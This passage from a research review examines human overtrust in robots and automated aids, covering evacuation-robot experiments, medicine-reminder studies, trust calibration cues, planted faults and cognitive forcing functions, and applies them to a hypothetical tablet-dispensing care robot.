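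Georgia Tech's press release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the purpose of the experiment. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. While the volunteer read behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was in another direction and marked with exit signs.

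The main experiment had 26 participants. The robot had earlier led 13 of them straight to the conference room and the other 13 first into the wrong room, where it circled. All 26 followed it in the emergency. The researchers then tried more obvious faults on another 16 people. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list five people in a group with an immobilized robot and six in a group whose robot gave incorrect guidance during the fire, which leaves five for a group with a "broken" robot.

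Reports of the result disagree because they count different people. The press release quotes Robinette as saying that "all of the volunteers" followed the robot, which is true of the 26 in the main experiment. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), he said that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, count the people who waited together with those who followed. By their figures, 27 of the 29 people with a faulty robot and all 13 with a good one stayed with it, for a total of 40 of 42, which is the source of the often repeated 95%. Counted the same way, Robinette's figures give 39 of 42, or 93%, and the one-person difference remains unexplained.

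For several participants, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. This seems to have made little difference. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as writing that the only way they found to stop people from following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some people headed for a dark room that furniture blocked. But the groups were tiny, so even if all five people in the "broken" group followed the robot, as the researchers' statement implies, up to 45% of people in general might still heed a warning that it had broken down.

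The exit sign was in plain view and offered an independent check that took only a glance, but few participants noticed it. Most participants said afterwards that they had recognised the robot's earlier mistake, so ignorance of its record doesn't explain why they followed it. Wagner and colleagues suggest that in an emergency people fix on the most obvious route, which here was the one the robot was pointing to, and never realise that they have a choice. If they are right, independent information does little good unless something directs people's attention to it.

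Participants may have had more ordinary reasons to follow the robot. They rated the emergency low for realism, and some took the smoke for part of the experiment. Others may have followed out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to finish. A field experiment by Booth and colleagues, which Wagner and colleagues recount, partly answers this objection, because the people in it didn't know they were in a study. A robot waited outside the locked door of a student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time. When it posed as a food delivery robot, individuals let it in about 80% of the time. Of the 15 people who thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, 13 opened the door.

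A later study, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), tested 112 unsuspecting participants, alone or in groups. A smoke alarm went off, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it, close to the 2016 figure. This confirms that people readily follow robots out of buildings, but following a guide to a usable exit is overtrust only if there was reason to doubt the guide. The evidence that people follow a robot after seeing it fail still comes mainly from the 29 people in the original experiment.

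### Odd requests and disputed medicine times

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested whether a robot's mistakes make people less willing to do as it asks in a home, which is calmer than a smoke-filled hallway and gives people time to think. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and the friend's robot received them. For some participants the robot moved smoothly and did what they selected, while for the others it carried out a selection wrongly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

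The robot then asked the visitor to do four unusual things: throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe, and log in with a password the robot supplied. People who had met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as the others. Compliance depended more on the request, particularly on whether its effects could be undone, so visitors could still weigh the consequences of a mistake.

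In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem and colleagues sorted the participants' explanations. Twenty-six of the 40 gave explanations that the researchers classed as "autopilot", such as that the request seemed odd but they followed instructions without questioning it. Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned the experiment as a reason, but the researchers never asked about it directly and suspect that the true number was higher. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, which makes obeying it more sensible than it looks, because a university is unlikely to let a visitor destroy somebody's real post.

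In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that of the tablet robot. They showed 176 people a video filmed from the point of view of a user who comes home and talks to a healthcare robot. The robot says it is four o'clock and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers it being due at five. Asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 people chose four o'clock, 53 chose five, one would not take the medicine and nine gave another answer. Of those who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's.

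The video came in four versions. In two of them the robot only stated the time, and in the other two it explained, using its records, that the schedule had been changed through a shared family account. The versions also differed in how sociable the robot was. Neither difference significantly affected what people chose, but the explanation changed what they thought had happened. Without the explanation, 50% blamed the user, most often for misremembering, and about 5% thought somebody else had altered the schedule. With it, 22% blamed the user and 35% thought somebody else had altered the schedule.

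People's choices varied strongly with the cause they suspected:

| Most likely cause, in the participant's view | People | Would follow the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own error | 63 | 87% |
| A change of clocks or time zone | 16 | 63% |
| A fault in the robot or its information | 35 | 46% |
| A change by somebody else | 35 | 34% |

Wang and colleagues see a tendency towards overtrust in these answers. That is debatable for the first group, because people do misremember times, a robot's schedule may be newer than a person's memory, and an hour makes little difference with many medicines. The answers in the rows about a faulty robot and a meddling relative are harder to defend, since 28 of the 70 people who gave one of those causes would still have taken the medicine when the robot said.

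The questionnaire's printed answers were to take the medicine at four, to take it at five, or not to take it. A careful person in that kitchen would read the label on the box or phone the pharmacy, and could wait until four o'clock to do so, but participants who wanted to check had to write that in under "other". The result therefore measures which of two unverified claims people prefer. It may overstate how many would act on the robot's word in a home where the prescription is stuck to the fridge. It may also understate the problem, because the participants, whose average age was 41, were judging a stranger's memory. An 82-year-old who has begun to doubt her own memory might accept the robot's claim more readily.

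### Whether lower trust means more checking

Designers who want people to check a robot more often try to lower their trust in it, assuming that less trust means more checking. In the pet-feeding study, trust rose over three weeks while checks fell, but the robot's clean record could have caused both. The demonstration video is a better test of the assumption because it changed trust without changing the robot's later performance. The two groups' trust differed by three points before the safari, but their checks did not differ significantly. The test was brief, though, because the trust gap had shrunk to 0.8 points after a week, leaving the groups with similar levels of trust for most of the safari.

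In *Verification Without Distrust*, Aung Pyae (2026) found no clear link between trust and checking among chatbot users. Pyae asked 153 people, most of them young and two thirds of them daily users, how far they agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers and that they double-check its information before acting on it. The correlation was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, it became −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04). Even a correlation of −0.28 would mean that differences in trust account for only about 8% of the differences in checking.

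This evidence applies only indirectly to care robots. People reported their own checking in answer to a single question, and 67% agreed that they double-check, but nobody observed whether they did. Checking a chatbot may also take only a quick search, whereas the son has to visit his mother and count tablets. People may keep up a quick check however much they trust the system, but drop a laborious one once they trust it enough. Pyae also compared different people at one moment. Even if trusting people check as much as sceptical ones, each person might check less as their own trust grows. Detecting that would require following the same people for weeks, and the pet-feeding study comes closest to doing so.

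The robot experiments show the same gap between what people say and what they do. In the Hertfordshire study, participants rated the faulty robot lower but obeyed it about as much. In the medicine study, people who followed the robot rated its performance at 4.68 out of 7, and people who followed the user's memory rated it at 4.25, a difference that was not significant. After the staged fire, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues think participants inferred this answer from what they had just done. If so, a trust questionnaire filled in afterwards partly measures reliance itself and can't explain it.

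Distrust changed behaviour in some of Wagner and colleagues' online experiments. Participants steered through an on-screen maze and chose before each of two rounds whether to have a robot guide them. One version offered up to a dollar for getting out quickly. After a bad first round, people said they trusted the robot less, but the share who followed it fell by only 30%. Some who no longer trusted it kept using it because they thought a poor guide was better than none.

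In another version, participants imagined a fire and had to find the exit within 30 seconds to survive. A single failure cut the share who followed the robot by 50%, roughly in line with the trust they reported. The stakes were imaginary, so they can hardly explain why people abandoned a bad guide on a screen but followed one through real smoke. A clearer difference is that the maze program asked everyone before the second round whether they wanted the robot's help, while nobody asked this in the hallway, where most people never looked at the sign.

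## Experiments with warnings, prompts and explanations

The question in the maze program was a prompt that reminded people they had a choice and left it to them. Prompts, warnings and explanations are the mildest countermeasures to overtrust, because anyone can ignore them. Researchers have tested them mostly with simulated drones, picture puzzles and on-screen buildings, and only occasionally with a robot in a real room.

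### Cues triggered by a person's own choices

Overtrust can sustain itself, because someone who leaves every task to a machine seldom sees anything that would change their mind. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tried to break this cycle with software that detects overtrust from behaviour and then gives a "trust calibration cue", a brief signal to think again.

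Each time the person hands a task to the machine, the software compares the machine's chance of success under the current conditions with the person's own. If the person would do better, it flags the choice. The cue appears when a choice is flagged and at least one of the previous two was flagged too. The software infers trust from what people do, so they don't have to fill in a trust questionnaire.

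In the first experiment, held online, participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at checkpoints. At each checkpoint they could rely on the drone's automatic inspection or examine the photograph themselves, which took about five seconds longer. In good weather the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and the automatic inspection's accuracy fell to 50%, while people who examined the photographs themselves were still right about 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout. The analysis covered 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 strayed from the route and ran out of time.

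| Cue | People | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct answers, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue hardly changed their behaviour, despite the thunder, the dark screen and the indicator. All four groups with cues did more by hand in the storm than before it, but only the group with the written message ("This choice might not be a good idea") differed significantly from the group without cues. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the word "choice" helped by pointing to what people could do next. The triangle and the cartoon eyes were just as noticeable as the message, so being noticeable was not enough to produce a significant difference.

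The differences in correct answers were not significant, although people with the written message became significantly better at telling potholes from intact road. The gain in correct answers is probably real too, but the groups were probably too small to confirm it. If people are right 86% of the time when they inspect manually and the drone is right 50% of the time, raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should raise accuracy from 58% to 73%, which is close to the observed figures. Even with the message, people left 37% of their inspections in the storm to the drone, which was wrong half the time.

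### Whether people go back to a reliable machine

A warning could also discourage people from using a machine when the machine works well. The first experiment couldn't show this, because the weather never improved. Okamura's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), reports two further experiments with changing weather. One repeated the pothole task with 70 people, about half of whom started in good weather. In the other, 32 people kept a drone on a 10-kilometre course and could override its autopilot at any moment. Both used a written message as the cue. The table gives the share of the work that people did by hand, excluding those who started the pothole task in bad weather.

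| Task and group | Good weather | Storm | Good weather again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes, with cues (18 people) | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Potholes, without cues (17) | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Steering, with cues (15) | 51% | 74% | 48% |
| Steering, without cues (17) | 67% | 69% | 57% |

In the pothole task, people with cues took over in the storm and went back to the automatic inspection afterwards, so correct reliance recovered. But the software also showed the message to people who worked by hand when the drone would have done better, which may have brought some of them back to the automatic inspection. A care robot that only told a family to check more would lack this prompt to rely on it again. Performance improved less than behaviour did. In the storm, the group with cues scored 1.25 on a measure of how well people told potholes from intact road, and the group without cues scored 1.12.

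People also learned without cues. Among those who started in bad weather, the group without cues did 63% of inspections by hand when the storm returned, close to the 71% in the group with cues. They learned quickly, but from a machine that failed every second time. Users of a robot that drops one dose in 500 have far fewer failures to learn from.

In the steering task, the main problem was too little trust. People without cues flew by hand most of the time even in good weather, when the autopilot was better than they were. The cues mainly reduced this unnecessary steering. In the storm, when overtrust was the danger, the two groups hardly differed. Drones in the group with cues strayed an average of 2.4 metres from the course, compared with 3.5 metres in the other group, a difference that fell just short of significance. Okamura suspects that the message had a milder effect than before because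 people had to read it while steering.

In all three experiments, the researchers controlled the weather, so the software always had data showing when the drone had become unreliable. A home robot may lack such data. A jammed outlet on the tablet robot, for example, would never trigger a cue. Cues of this kind suit conditions that a robot can sense or log, such as poor light, or a recent refill or software update, after which failures tend to cluster.

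### Giving fewer cues

People tire of repeated messages, especially spoken ones. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, therefore built a program that gives a cue only when it is likely to help. Before each task, the program predicts how likely the person is to rely on the AI with a cue and without one. It shows the cue only if doing so would bring that likelihood closer to the AI's actual chance of success by more than a set margin.

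In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The program predicted a 34.9% chance that the participant would rely on the AI without a cue and a 65.7% chance with one. The cue would reduce the gap between the probabilities of success and reliance from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7, so the program showed it, and the participant rightly left the task to the AI.

The tasks were 60 CAPTCHA images of distorted letters and digits, half of which the AI could read. The cue was the AI's confidence in its answer. Fukuchi and Yamada trained the program on the choices of 151 people who had received cues at random, and it could predict such choices with 81.6% accuracy. They then tested it on 52 new participants. Their score for people's decisions fell when someone gave the AI an image it would misread or kept one it would have read correctly, so a loss of correct reliance would have lowered it.

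Decisions got worse as random cues became fewer, but the number of selected cues made little difference. The researchers report no overall figure for the reduction in cues because they set the number themselves by changing the margin. One participant, whose target of 20% meant about 12 cues instead of 60, received none for the first five images. That participant gave the AI three images that it misread, then kept one that it would have read correctly. Giving far fewer cues can therefore still leave a person without one when they need it.

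The comparison has a weakness, since the people who received random cues took part earlier and the researchers did not randomly assign everyone to a group. The method also needs a lot of data. The program learned from about 9,000 choices, which a robot manufacturer could collect but a single household could not.

### Robots that state their limits or doubts

People in that experiment could use the confidence figure to decide which images to keep. A vaguer statement of doubt may only make them rely less on every answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2026 paper on how people and AI systems settle what they are talking about, describes earlier work in which hedged answers made people less confident in an AI and less likely to accept its answers, but no more accurate in their decisions. Presumably they rejected more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. In another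 experiment it describes, confidence scores led people to rely more on the answers the AI was surer of, but decisions did not improve because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Similarly, a warning that a robot may have misread a label is of little use to someone who can't read the label either.

Experiments with robots that state their limits are few and small. Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, had a 32-centimetre humanoid robot mime or describe words for a person to guess, with a chocolate at stake. In the third of five rounds the robot explained its limitations, in the fourth it was mean or played against its partner, and in the fifth it apologised. Technical problems reduced the sample from 24 participants to 14. Their trust ratings were significantly lower after the fourth round than after the first, and rose again after the apology. Jelínek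 and Fischer report no separate effect for the third round.

Ratings of the robot's moral qualities fell clearly after the mean round, but ratings of its performance did not change significantly. Lowering trust in this way would do little to help the son, who does not object to the robot's character but needs to doubt its outlet. The researchers did not measure whether anyone relied on the robot less.

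People also tend to give more weight to what they see a machine do than to what it tells them. The 2026 paper on referential uncertainty cites a finding that an AI's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. It also calls for standard signals of what a robot can and cannot do, comparable to traffic signals, so that people don't have to learn new ones for each machine. First sessions are a sensible start, but in the pet-feeding experiment most of the effect of a bad demonstration on trust had gone after a week. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI* also identifies the user who has had many uneventful handovers as the most important case, and one that single-session studies cannot capture. A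 family would probably need to see the robot's limits again from time to time.

### Explanations that make people follow

An explanation can make people rely on a robot more without giving them better reasons to. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested this in an on-screen office building in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room by a roundabout route, including a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an emergency then began, a crowd of animated figures ran one way, while the robot pointed the other way and displayed a message.

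| Message | People | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 59 | 12% |
| A bare request to follow | 59 | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 60 | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 60 | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 59 | 44% |

The reason "because I am a robot" contains no information, and its effect is uncertain. The rise from 12% to 25% was not significant, and the reason added only three percentage points to the bare request. The last two messages did raise the figure significantly above that for no message, but they gave participants little useful information. The title "emergency robot" does not indicate where the exit is. The claim about the closest exit had no basis, because both exits were equally far away, and participants could not check it.

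Following the robot did no harm in this simulation because its exit was as good as the crowd's. The experiment shows that messages can persuade people to follow a robot that has performed poorly, but not whether people would follow it into a dead end after an explanation. Nayyar and colleagues did not include a robot with a good record, so the effect on correct reliance is unknown. They surveyed people's beliefs about the robot but report the answers for all messages together, so changes in belief cannot be compared with changes in behaviour.

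Explanations don't always have this effect. In the disputed-medicine experiment by Wang and colleagues, the robot's explanation did not significantly change which time people chose. The results may differ because of the pressure of an emergency, or because many people already followed the medicine robot's advice without an explanation.

A reason that people can check would be safer than one they have to take on trust. If the tablet robot told the son that 22 tablets should remain in the box, he could count them, but he would have no way to check a statement that its sensors had confirmed the delivery.

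### Rude interruptions and missed alerts

Home robots also have to get people's attention when something is wrong. Menon and Holthaus argue in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?* that a robot can lose that attention by behaving rudely. They define a robot's social credibility as how well it follows the social norms of its setting, for instance by not interrupting a conversation or following someone into the bathroom. Frequent or badly timed interruptions lower it. If it falls below a "disengagement threshold", people start to ignore the robot or switch it off, and then they also miss safety warnings, such as one about the oven. Menon and Holthaus cite drivers who wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it was useful.

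Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, in *How a Robot’s Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, tested part of this argument with 30 people in the University of Hertfordshire's research house. Each participant sat in the living room solving Sudoku puzzles while a wheeled robot patrolled. The robot interrupted them four times to report that the oven was on, that some power plugs were on (twice), and that another robot in the bedroom was overheating. Participants knew they could ignore it.

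The robot was polite to 15 people. It approached from the front, kept a suitable distance and began with "Excuse me?" With the other 15, it passed too close, interrupted from behind with its head down and began with "Hey!" The wording of the hazard alert was the same in both groups. The researchers recorded whether people got up, whether they switched the appliance off and, for the plugs and the second robot, how long that took.

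People tended to respond more often to the polite robot, especially at the second warning about the plugs. Some people with the rude robot got up to look but then left the appliance on, and those who switched off the plugs took longer on average. The polite robot also got slightly better ratings on most scales, including competence and likeability. None of these differences was statistically significant. With 15 people in each group, even 14 responses in one and nine in the other would not have been a significant difference. The results only justify running a larger study.

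The study also tested politeness, and interrupted everyone the same number of times. The only evidence on frequency is that fewer people responded to the second warning, about the plugs, than to the first, about the oven. Irritation could explain this, but people also rated the plugs as much less dangerous than the oven and may have seen no point in getting up again.

The design advice goes further than this evidence. *Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon's guidance for social care, recommends that a robot close to losing its user's attention drop or delay alerts that are not critical to safety, or deliver them more quietly and approach more slowly. Menon and Holthaus say that offers of food or drink, greetings and entertainment can wait, while a warning about the oven should still be urgent. Ranking messages this way is sensible and easy to do, but which messages can wait depends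 on the person. For Brian Marquis in New Hampshire, a prompt to drink water is part of his care, and a robot that dropped it to keep his attention would fail to provide that care.

Making a robot more polite and attentive might also deepen overtrust. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong"* (2025), participants took turns with a robot in an outdoor search, then did a reasoning test in which the robot recommended an answer to each item. As the title indicates, people trusted an attentive robot even when it was wrong. The qualities that make people heed a robot's alerts may also make them accept its mistakes, so a polite robot still needs an independent check.

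### What prompts cost in attention

Even a useful prompt takes attention from something else. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constantly monitoring information about a machine can increase people's workload, which is one reason researchers turned to cues that appear only when needed. When Nayyar and colleagues compared long and short explanations among 116 people, 39% followed the robot after the long one and 42% after the short one, but the long one added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. For comparison, people in the other experiment took roughly half a minute to get out.

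In the drone experiments, the automatic inspection was wrong half the time during the storm, so the message to think again was often justified. A tablet-dispensing robot that asked the son to check after every delivery would send him about 730 prompts a year. If the robot failed once in 500 doses, he would find a missed tablet about once every eight months. He would probably soon stop reading the prompts, much as nurses and carers stop responding to alarms that are usually false. If jams came only after the monthly refill, 12 prompts a year would be enough. All these experiments with prompts lasted a single session, so it is unknown whether people would still act on the twelfth prompt.

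## Experiments with planted faults, required checks and cheaper checks

People can ignore a prompt, so researchers have also tried stronger measures. They have let people experience a machine's failures, made them do some of its work themselves, and made its answers easier to check. The main experiments used a simulated life-support system, a flight simulator, photographs of meals, and mazes on a screen. None used a robot, and most participants were students or online workers. Whether the results hold for a care robot depends on how often it fails, what a check involves, and who can do it.

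### Robots that fail on purpose

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that designers could interrupt a long run of good experiences by programming a machine to fail harmlessly at regular intervals. For example, a coffee machine could pour too much water into about every third espresso. Its owner would still like the coffee but would not leave the room while the cup filled. But the researchers object that such failures would inconvenience users and harm the manufacturer's reputation. They think small signs of imperfection are more realistic, such as faulty grammar in a talking robot, which they expect might even make the robot more likeable.

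Similarly, one proposal is that a robot teaching young children might now and then call a ball a chair, or make a mistake at something outside its main job, so that children keep trusting its lessons but do not think it knows everything. A mistake outside the main job would not suit the tablet robot, because the fault has to occur in the function that people have stopped checking. Faulty grammar gives the son no reason to doubt the outlet, and if it makes him fonder of the robot, he may check even less.

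Planted faults also deceive people unless they have agreed to them beforehand. The son could agree to let the care agency plant faults without notice, much as office workers accept fire drills. His mother might not be able to agree if she had dementia, and an empty cup could upset her. Knowing about planted faults may also lead the son to dismiss a real fault, such as four surplus tablets, as a test. He would have to report every fault as if it were real, and the agency would have to tell him quickly which ones it had planted.

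### Training with missed alarms

The best experiments on exposure to failures come from a laboratory in Berlin. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the cause and listed what to do. The students could check the aid by clicking on gauges, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds, but they also had to attend to two side tasks.

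The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of ten faults for the other half, whom the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. During the 100-minute test, the aid missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw missed alarms in training |
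|---|---|---|
| Gauge clicks per minute before a fault occurred | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to about eight of ten people against two of eleven, so the effect was large but the estimate is imprecise. The warning alone did little to prepare people for that fault. On the second one, those who had only been warned did nearly as well as the others, because they too had now seen the aid fail. Planted faults can give people this experience when nothing is at stake.

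The students applied the lesson only to alarms. Both groups opened about 60% of the gauges they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, and 74% of all participants accepted the false diagnosis at the end, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people who were shown false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but did not watch the gauges more closely when no alarm had sounded.

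A family that once found a planted empty cup might therefore start looking into cups but still never test the emergency pendant. Every function whose failure would do harm needs its own planted fault. But families might also generalise more than the students, who had spent hours learning how the system worked and could tell its functions apart. Someone who sees the robot as a single thing might stop using its reliable reminders after finding one empty cup.

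### How long the effect lasts

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a similar simulation to follow the effect of one failure over a longer period. They trained 88 engineering students, then gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the test session. The aid then gave some students five correct diagnoses in a row and others 20, which took up to two hours, before it gave a final, wrong diagnosis. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

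| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing one early failure cut the error rate by about 16 percentage points, but with only 11 errors, the true reduction could be from about 2 to 30 points. The two errors by people who had seen a failure both came after the long run of correct diagnoses. That is consistent with the effect fading, but two errors are too few to show that it does.

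Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly, taking about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one wrong one. Checking, however, stayed high throughout. Students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the gauges they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. This fits the weak link between trust and checking in the robot and chatbot studies. It is also encouraging for planted faults, because a family might keep checking without having to feel uneasy about the robot.

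However, even the students who had seen no failure opened 92% of the necessary gauges. They were paid €70, had been drilled in checking and knew that the session would end. The son, by contrast, had stopped counting by the fifth month. No experiment of this kind shows whether a planted fault would bring back a habit that someone has lost.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about training. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are consistent with their conclusion about practice, since practising with a machine that works gives people no failure to learn from, and with their conclusion about instructions, since the warning helped little. On training, the two experiments support the milder conclusion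 that seeing a function fail makes people less likely to miss its next failure, though some still do.

### Looking without seeing

Some students followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had opened every gauge that contradicted it. To find out why, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had made a decision and asked what the gauges had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary gauge. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

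An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 56 students, gave a similar result. Eighteen followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the gauges they needed. The students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each gauge, while those who missed it had spent no longer than when the aid was right.

In the same way, the son could open the tablet box every Sunday, glance inside and close it without noticing that there were too many tablets. If the care agency required a weekly check and a sensor on the lid recorded it, he would have a perfect record. The agency would do better to ask him for something he can only know by looking carefully, such as the number of tablets left. The app should not show the expected number first, because he could then enter it without counting.

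Planted faults could show whether the son counts the tablets. Suppose a nurse secretly adds one tablet to the box each month, which leaves the same count as a missed dose. If the son reports nine of the 12 extra tablets in a year, the best estimate is that his count catches 75% of missed doses, although the true figure could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. A year of planted faults is therefore enough to distinguish a careful count from one done only for show, but not a good count from a very good one.

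The added tablet should be a dummy, because a son who believes his mother missed a dose may give her the surplus tablet, and if it were a real blood thinner, she would have taken too much. Planted faults also add work. A robot that fails once in 500 doses misses one or two tablets a year, so about nine in ten of the faults in the box would be planted. If the son needed 20 minutes to report and resolve each one, the planted faults would take him four hours a year, in addition to the nurse's time.

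### Giving the task back for ten minutes

Operators can also switch a machine off for a while and let people do its work, instead of making it fail. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in a flight simulator in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while watching for failures in the automation that ran the engine task. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

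In the first 40 minutes, all the groups missed most of the automation's failures. After ten minutes of manual work, the two groups that did it detected significantly more failures than before, although the automation was running the engine again. The experiment lasted 90 minutes, so the improvement may have worn off soon afterwards. The cause is also uncertain. People may have remembered what the engine gauges meant, or the interruption may have drawn their attention back to a task they had stopped watching.

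Giving the task only to people who monitor poorly saves everyone else time, but someone first has to identify them. The automation in the simulator failed often enough to show who they were. If a tablet-dispensing robot misses only one or two doses a year, it would take years to discover that the son had stopped looking, unless somebody planted faults or kept a record of his counts.

Manual work also preserves skills. In the Berlin experiment with 56 students, some had an aid that carried out repairs automatically once they approved them, while others did at least part of the work themselves. Between the first and last blocks, the students who did some of the work got better at keeping the system stable without help, but those with the fully automatic aid did not improve comparably. A family that has not handled the tablets for a year might similarly be unsure what to do when the robot is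 away for repair.

At home, the son might give the tablets himself on one day each month. He would take over two of about 60 doses, or 3% of the robot's work, compared with 11% of the time in the flight simulator. He would see a jam when he opened the box, but it would last 15 days on average before he found it, so he would still need a more frequent check.

This countermeasure does not work if the person cannot do the task. Someone who needs a robot to lift a spoon cannot take over for ten minutes, and someone with dementia may not be able to manage their own medication safely. A carer then has to do the task during the manual period, which takes up time the robot was supposed to free.

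### Deciding before the machine answers

Another kind of required check, called a cognitive forcing function, makes people think before they accept an answer. Similar methods in medicine and aviation include checklists and pauses in which a doctor must consider another diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. One forcing design made people answer before they saw the suggestion, then let them revise their answer. Another showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The results for these three designs did not differ significantly,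 so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing did not improve results across all meals. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time in the ordinary designs and 67% in the forcing designs. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) likewise note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that forcing functions reduce reliance on correct answers as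 well as incorrect ones.

The forcing designs therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the designs are worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With a robot that fails once in 500 doses, an overlooked failure would have to be roughly 130 times as bad as a false suspicion for the designs to be worthwhile. Both thresholds are rough because the five-point loss is a rough estimate. A missed blood thinner may well be 130 times as bad as an unnecessary recount, but it is not 130 times as bad as a second dose that the son gives because he miscounted.

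People disliked the forcing designs less than later summaries suggest. In the meal experiment, they rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs a little less and were a little less keen to use them often, but neither difference was significant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, nevertheless describes the most effective designs in this research as often frustrating, complex or cumbersome for users.

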